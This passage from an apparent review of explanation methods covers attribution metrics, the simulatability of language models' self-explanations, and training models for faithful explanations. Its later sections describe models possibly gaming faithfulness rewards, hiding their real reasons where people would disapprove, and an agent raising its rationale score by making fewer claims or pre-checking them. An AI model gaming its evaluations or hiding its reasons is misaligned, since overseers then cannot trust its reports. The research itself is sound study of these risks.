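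The correction often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it barely changed the order of the explanation methods for any one model. It therefore probably doesn't affect Zhou and Shah's comparison, which used a single model. The corrected scores also show how much room for improvement remains. On longer reviews, the best method's comprehensiveness was 75% of the way from the worst possible ranking to the best for one model, and 44% for another.

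The beam sometimes has to be much wider than in Zhou and Shah's experiments. Keeping five rankings was enough for the limits to settle on most datasets, but Edin and colleagues needed 1,000 for one collection of news articles, even though the texts were short. They suspect that some words in these articles matter only in combination, and that a narrow beam discards them before the search adds the words they combine with.

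### When the best sets are not nested

Words or features that matter only in combination also cause a problem that no search can solve. For example, a lender might consider savings, a job offer and a work permit. Savings alone give an applicant a 0.6 chance of approval, and adding just one of the other two raises it to 0.7. Without savings, an applicant with only one of the other two, or neither, has no chance. An applicant with both a job offer and a work permit is certain to be approved, with or without savings.

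The best single feature is savings, which scores 0.6. The best pair is the job offer and the work permit, which scores 1.0 and does not include savings. A ranking adds one feature at a time, so its top two features always include its top one, and no ranking can identify both the best single feature and the best pair.

| Explanation | Output with the top feature | Output with the top two | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
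|---|---|---|---|
| Savings, job offer, work permit | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.425 |
| Job offer, work permit, savings | 0 | 1.0 | 0.500 |
| The best set of each size, chosen separately | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.350 |

The ranking with the best sufficiency puts savings first. An applicant who takes its top two features gets a pair that scores 0.7, although another pair scores 1.0. The metric averages over feature sets of all sizes, so the best ranking is a compromise between them. If savings alone scored only 0.2, a ranking that started with the job offer would have the better total, but a beam search that kept only one ranking would choose savings first and miss it.

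According to Møller and colleagues, such cases cannot arise if the best feature set of each size contains the best set of the next smaller size. A single ranking is then optimal at every size and also has the best area under the curve. The condition holds if the model adds up separate contributions from the features. Møller and colleagues concede that it is arguably unrealistic for many models, but argue that anyone who presents a single heat map implicitly assumes it, since otherwise each size would need its own map. Fong and colleagues compute separate maps in this way, running a new search for the extremal mask of each area.

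Fel and colleagues make the same point about another metric in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022). The metric is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction when only the $k$ top-ranked features may change. The best set of features can differ drastically from one $k$ to the next, so there may be no attribution that is optimal for every $k$. For their own method, they prove only that it gives the best set for every $k$ from $m$ upwards if the smallest change that alters the prediction is unique and affects $m$ features. This may be little help for images, because the smallest change often affects nearly every pixel, and the guarantee then covers only the few largest values of $k$.

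If a user wants exactly two features, it is better to choose the pair directly, as methods with a fixed number of features do. A ranking is useful when the user has not yet decided how many features to read, but some of the sets it gives may not be the best of their size.

### Definitions and evaluations

Zhou and Shah draw a general conclusion, which they call the duality of definition and evaluation. Any metric defines an explainer, namely the one that returns the explanation with the best score. Conversely, any explainer defines a metric. If $d(x)$ is the explanation that LIME gives for $x$, one can score every other explanation $e$ by

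$$m(x, e) = -\lVert e - d(x)\rVert,$$

its closeness to LIME's. LIME is then optimal by construction. Researchers treat gradients and LIME almost always as definitions, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency almost always as evaluations, but nothing in the mathematics requires this.

The second half of the duality relies on the trivial loss that every method minimises, and nobody would accept closeness to LIME as a measure of quality without a reason to trust LIME. The assumption behind comprehensiveness, that deleting important words should change the output, can at least be debated without mentioning any explainer. The duality is more useful as a warning about benchmark tables. When a method wins on a metric, this shows that two definitions of importance agree, but it isn't independent evidence that either is correct.

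Hsia and colleagues consider a metric suitable as a benchmark only if serious efforts to optimise it necessarily bring the progress people want. They argue that the ImageNet error rate met this condition because lowering it required real advances in computer vision. They think a suitable measure for explanations may still appear, and point out that privacy researchers criticised and discarded several definitions before settling on the one in use today.

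Zhou and Shah would rather measure what they call demonstrable utility, which means that an explanation makes a measurable difference to a practical task, compared with having no explanation or an older one. Developers use explanations to find spurious patterns, auditors use them to check a model for discrimination, and doctors or judges might use them in making decisions. They cite studies that cast doubt on the value of current explanations for all three purposes, and they did not test their own with users. Such a test might use a case they mention, a skin cancer model that relies on the marks surgeons draw around a lesion. One group of doctors would see the highest-scoring explanations and another would see LIME's, and the researchers would count how many in each group noticed that the model relied on the marks.

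## Optimising the written explanations of language models

Zhou and Shah wanted to judge explanations by whether they help with a practical task. Predicting what a model will do next is one task that suits written explanations. If a bank's language model refuses an applicant and writes that her income was too low, a reader should expect it to approve a similar applicant who earns more. If it refuses the second applicant too, the explanation was misleading, however sensible it sounded.

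### Testing an explanation by prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a number. A second language model, the predictor, sees a question, the tested model's answer and a related question. It predicts the tested model's answer to the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised simulatability gain is

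$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where the two values of $A$ are the shares of correct predictions. If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of its errors, so the NSG is 1/3. Misleading explanations give a negative value. Subtracting the accuracy without explanations matters because similar questions often get the same answer, so a predictor can do well by guessing that nothing changes.

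Mayne and colleagues took their questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. They wrote each case out as text and paired it with another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Because the related questions come from the datasets, they are plausible, unlike most of the houses in Koriche and colleagues' samples. The tests covered 7,000 pairs, five predictors and 18 models from families that were current at the start of 2026. The models explained their answers either before or after giving them, in random order.

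Every model's explanations raised accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The average NSG was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

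Some prediction errors occur because models answer the same question differently on different occasions. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always picked the model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so inconsistent answers account for only some of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the drop is small. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other families, which therefore achieved 88% of the gain. This share was even higher for the other four families. Most of the benefit may come from reasons that any capable model would guess from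 the question and the answer.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar comparison with human users as well as language models. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

### Texts as candidates

Mayne and colleagues compare their test with the way LIME and SHAP fit a surrogate. In their test, the related questions serve as the neighbourhood and the written explanation serves as the surrogate. However, a surrogate computes its own predictions, whereas a written explanation needs a predictor to read it and make them, so the NSG also depends on the predictor's abilities.

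A text can also describe interactions that a linear surrogate cannot. For example, the sentence "The lender approves anyone with a high income and either a house or a guarantor" fully describes a rule that three scores cannot reproduce.

Mayne and colleagues measured explanations but did not optimise them, though they suggest using the NSG as a training incentive. The accuracy without an explanation does not depend on the text, so the best text is the one that makes $A_{\text{with}}$ highest. The formula does not penalise length, so a text that listed the model's answer to every related question would score 1. Optimising the NSG therefore requires a limit on length, much as attributions need a limit on the number of features.

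Finding the best text is much harder than finding the best vector. The infidelity optimum has a closed form, and La Rosa and Gilpin could bound the scores of whole groups of formulas. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{250}$ texts of 50 tokens, and there is no obvious way to bound the score of every text that begins "I refused because". A search can return the best text it has tried, but without proof that no other text scores better.

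### Explaining a formula until a reader can recover it

The search is easiest to follow when the model being explained is itself a formula. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, study symbolic regression, which looks for a formula that fits a dataset. They want the least detailed text $g$ from which a reader can recover the formula $f$:

$$\min_g\ \text{detail}(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_x |\hat f_g(x) - f(x)| \le \tau,$$

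where $\hat f_g$ is the formula that the reader extracts from the text. The tolerance $\tau$ is 2% of the standard deviation of the output. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model, the explainer, sees the formula and describes it at the lowest of five levels of detail. Level 0 gives only the overall trend, level 1 names each term and its direction, and level 4 interprets every term mathematically.
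2. The same language model with different instructions, the validator, reads the text and writes down the formula it describes.
3. A program compares the two formulas on 200 random inputs and accepts the text if the largest difference is within the tolerance.
4. If the validator fails twice, the explainer moves up one level. If it fails at level 4, the run ends without an explanation.

Each dataset had 50 runs, made up of ten fitted formulas with five attempts to explain each.

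| Dataset | Successful runs | Median level needed |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 80% | 1 |
| Friedman #1 (synthetic) | 62% | 2 |
| Friedman #2 (synthetic) | 100% | 1 |
| Synthetic polynomial | 88% | 2 |
| Synthetic trigonometric | 90% | 1 |

Of the 250 runs, 84.0% succeeded, and 57.2% did so at level 0 or 1. The formulas for the trigonometric data explained at most 30% of the variance, but the texts still described these formulas accurately in 90% of the runs, as post-hoc explanations should.

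Some of the successes at level 1 are puzzling, because a reader who knows only that the output rises with some term can't work out the term's coefficient to within such a small tolerance. The successful texts probably stated the numbers anyway, except where the formula had no coefficients, as on Friedman #2, where it was always $x_1 x_2$. The objective rewards stating the formula in words, which does little for a person who could not understand it in symbols. Mayrhuber and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether experts find the texts useful.

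The level reached is also not proven to be the minimum, because the explainer writes only one text per level. On four of the five datasets, the level varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between formulas. On its second attempt, the validator receives its own wrong formula and the size of the error, which is help that a human reader would not have.

### When the explainer is the model explained

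A language model that explains its own answers offers a second way to make explanations accurate, which is to change the answers. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train a model on pairs of prompts. One prompt asks how the model handles some kind of request, and the other is a request of that kind. The model's explanation $e$ and its behaviour $y$ come from separate conversations, and training maximises

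$$\mathbb{E}_{e,\,y}\,[\phi(e, y)],$$

where $\phi$ is high when the explanation fits the behaviour. Training can adjust the explanations, the behaviour or both.

In one experiment, a model learned to simulate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. Pres and colleagues then rewarded it for stating probabilities that matched its own flips of 40 of the coins. On ten other coins, for which it had never seen a stated probability, the $R^2$ between its statements and its flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

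In another experiment, the explanations were rules about which requests the model refuses. Training the explanations raised a separate model's accuracy in predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the model's behaviour instead cut the failure rate on a benchmark of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%.

Training a model's behaviour can make it match the model's explanations, but it also changes the model, so it doesn't produce a post-hoc explanation of the original. This doesn't help an auditor who has to explain last month's refusals. Training only the explanations can also change the model's answers, because the same weights produce both. One therefore has to check that the answers have stayed the same. Searching for an attribution doesn't require this check, because the model stays fixed during the search.

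### Mentioning what changed the answer

Another objective applies to explanations written after the answer. Researchers insert a word into a question and record whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. An older metric, the Counterfactual Test, measures how often the explanation mentions the word when the answer changes. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in its explanation.

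In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) propose the phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an inserted word changes a model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions that word. They prove that a model cannot score above zero if its mentions are statistically independent of what influenced it. The score also depends on how often insertions change the answer. A model that mentions 80% of the influential words and 20% of the others scores 0.60 if half of the insertions change the answer, but about 0.15 if 1% do.

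Siegel and colleagues also warned that people might optimise faithfulness metrics directly. Even under the phi-CCT, a model could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, the only words their test inserts. If training also rewarded human approval, a model could learn to be faithful except where people would disapprove of its real reasons.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, then trained models on a version of this metric. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential insertion or omitted one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise. They balanced the data so that never mentioning the insertion would earn the reward only half the time.

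They trained two models with about eight billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. With random words as insertions, the phi-CCT on new questions reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. With hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it rose from close to zero before training to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. The paper also reports 0.664 and 0.607 for a different task, in which models answer yes or no to whether an insertion changed their answer, so one pair may be a copying error.

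The improvement carried over to other sets of questions but hardly to other kinds of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on random words. Training it on hints did not have the same effect on random words, and Qwen showed no such effect in either direction. If the models had learned a general rule to disclose whatever influences them, that rule should have worked for both kinds of insertion.

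Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were exploiting the reward. The explanations became shorter, especially when they left out the insertion, but did not copy more of the question. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention a word that had no influence, but it may also leave out context that a reader needs. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered before training the models and did not measure how much the answers changed afterwards, so part of the gain could come from changes in the answers.

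### Reasoning written before the answer

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, can influence that answer. Faithfulness tests usually measure whether the answer depends on this reasoning, but an answer cannot depend on an explanation written after it. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), treats the two kinds of text separately. Its chapter on chain of thought reprints *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models on one faithfulness metric and scores them on the others.

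| Metric | What the researchers do | What should happen if the reasoning is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | cut the reasoning short | the answer changes |
| Adding Mistake | insert an error and let the model continue | the answer changes |
| Filler Token | replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols | the answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | reword the first part and let the model continue | the answer stays the same |
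| Unlearning | remove the knowledge behind one step from the model's weights | the answer changes |
| CC-SHAP | compare the Shapley values of the input words for the reasoning and for the answer | the two sets are similar |

For each question, Sun and colleagues sampled several chains of thought and scored them on one metric. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst. They used three models with four to eight billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and LogiQA on logic. CC-SHAP took too much computation to use in training, so they used it only for evaluation.

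Training on one of the first four metrics in the table raised another of the four in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If the training had moved the other scores up or down at random, about 36 would have risen on each dataset. The clearest conflict was that training on Adding Mistake lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model trained to react to changes in its reasoning may also react to harmless rewording.

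They recommend Unlearning as the more reliable training target. Training on it raised the other metrics in 47 of 55 cases (85%), but training on the first four metrics raised Unlearning about as often, in 40 of 48 cases (83%). The count of 55 also leaves out Llama trained by imitation on LogiQA. A better argument for the recommendation is that the gains in Unlearning varied widely with the training metric. On LogiQA, training on Filler Token produced 79% of the gain from training on Unlearning directly, while training on Early Answering produced 23%.

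Most of the changes were small. Averaged over all metrics, most of which run from −1 to 1, scores rose by 0.013 with imitation and 0.020 with preference training. The training also fell far short of the best achievable scores. On OpenBookQA, training Llama on Early Answering raised its Early Answering score from 0.121 to 0.148, but training it on Filler Token raised the same score to 0.167. Combining the weight changes from both raised it to 0.376, though this moved Paraphrasing further from its ideal value of zero. Any failure of transfer in these experiments therefore occurred after only a little training on a metric, and much stronger optimisation could give different results.

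### Scoring better by saying less

A high score can also come from giving fewer reasons. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies a language model that designs machine-learning systems and states the reasons for its choices. To check a claim that a feature is important, a program removes the feature, retrains the system and measures the drop in accuracy. Other kinds of claim have similar checks. The rationale score is essentially the average drop over all the claims.

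Because the score is an average, claims that cause no drop lower it. If an explanation makes eight claims, of which two cause drops of 0.04 and the rest cause none, it scores 0.01. With only those two claims, it would score 0.04, although the system is the same and the reader learns nothing new. Leaving out the other six claims may improve the explanation, but the score would be just as high if it also left out one of the two useful claims.

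Lee and colleagues added the score to the objective of a search loop, in which the model proposes a design, receives its results and tries again. The number of claims did not fall significantly, even when the score had a very large weight. When they explained the scoring rule to the model and told it to make fewer claims, it did so on four of six tasks, by 18% to 35%. The search may have missed this strategy because the feedback did not include the number of claims and no run had more than 38 proposals. Lee and colleagues therefore do not take the null result from the search as evidence that the score is robust.

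They are equally cautious about their original system, which gave the score little weight. The score's contribution to the objective was less than 9% of the typical variation in accuracy, so exploiting it could have improved the objective very little. The absence of exploitation in such a system does not show that the score would withstand optimisation.

A problem appeared when the model could run some of the checks before settling on its claims. On four of the six tasks, it made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed. The rationale score on new data fell by about half or more on three tasks, including two of those four. The decline was clear on only one of the three, and special scoring rules for small designs may explain part of it. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims separately from the score and measuring faithfulness on data that the model could not use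 for its checks.
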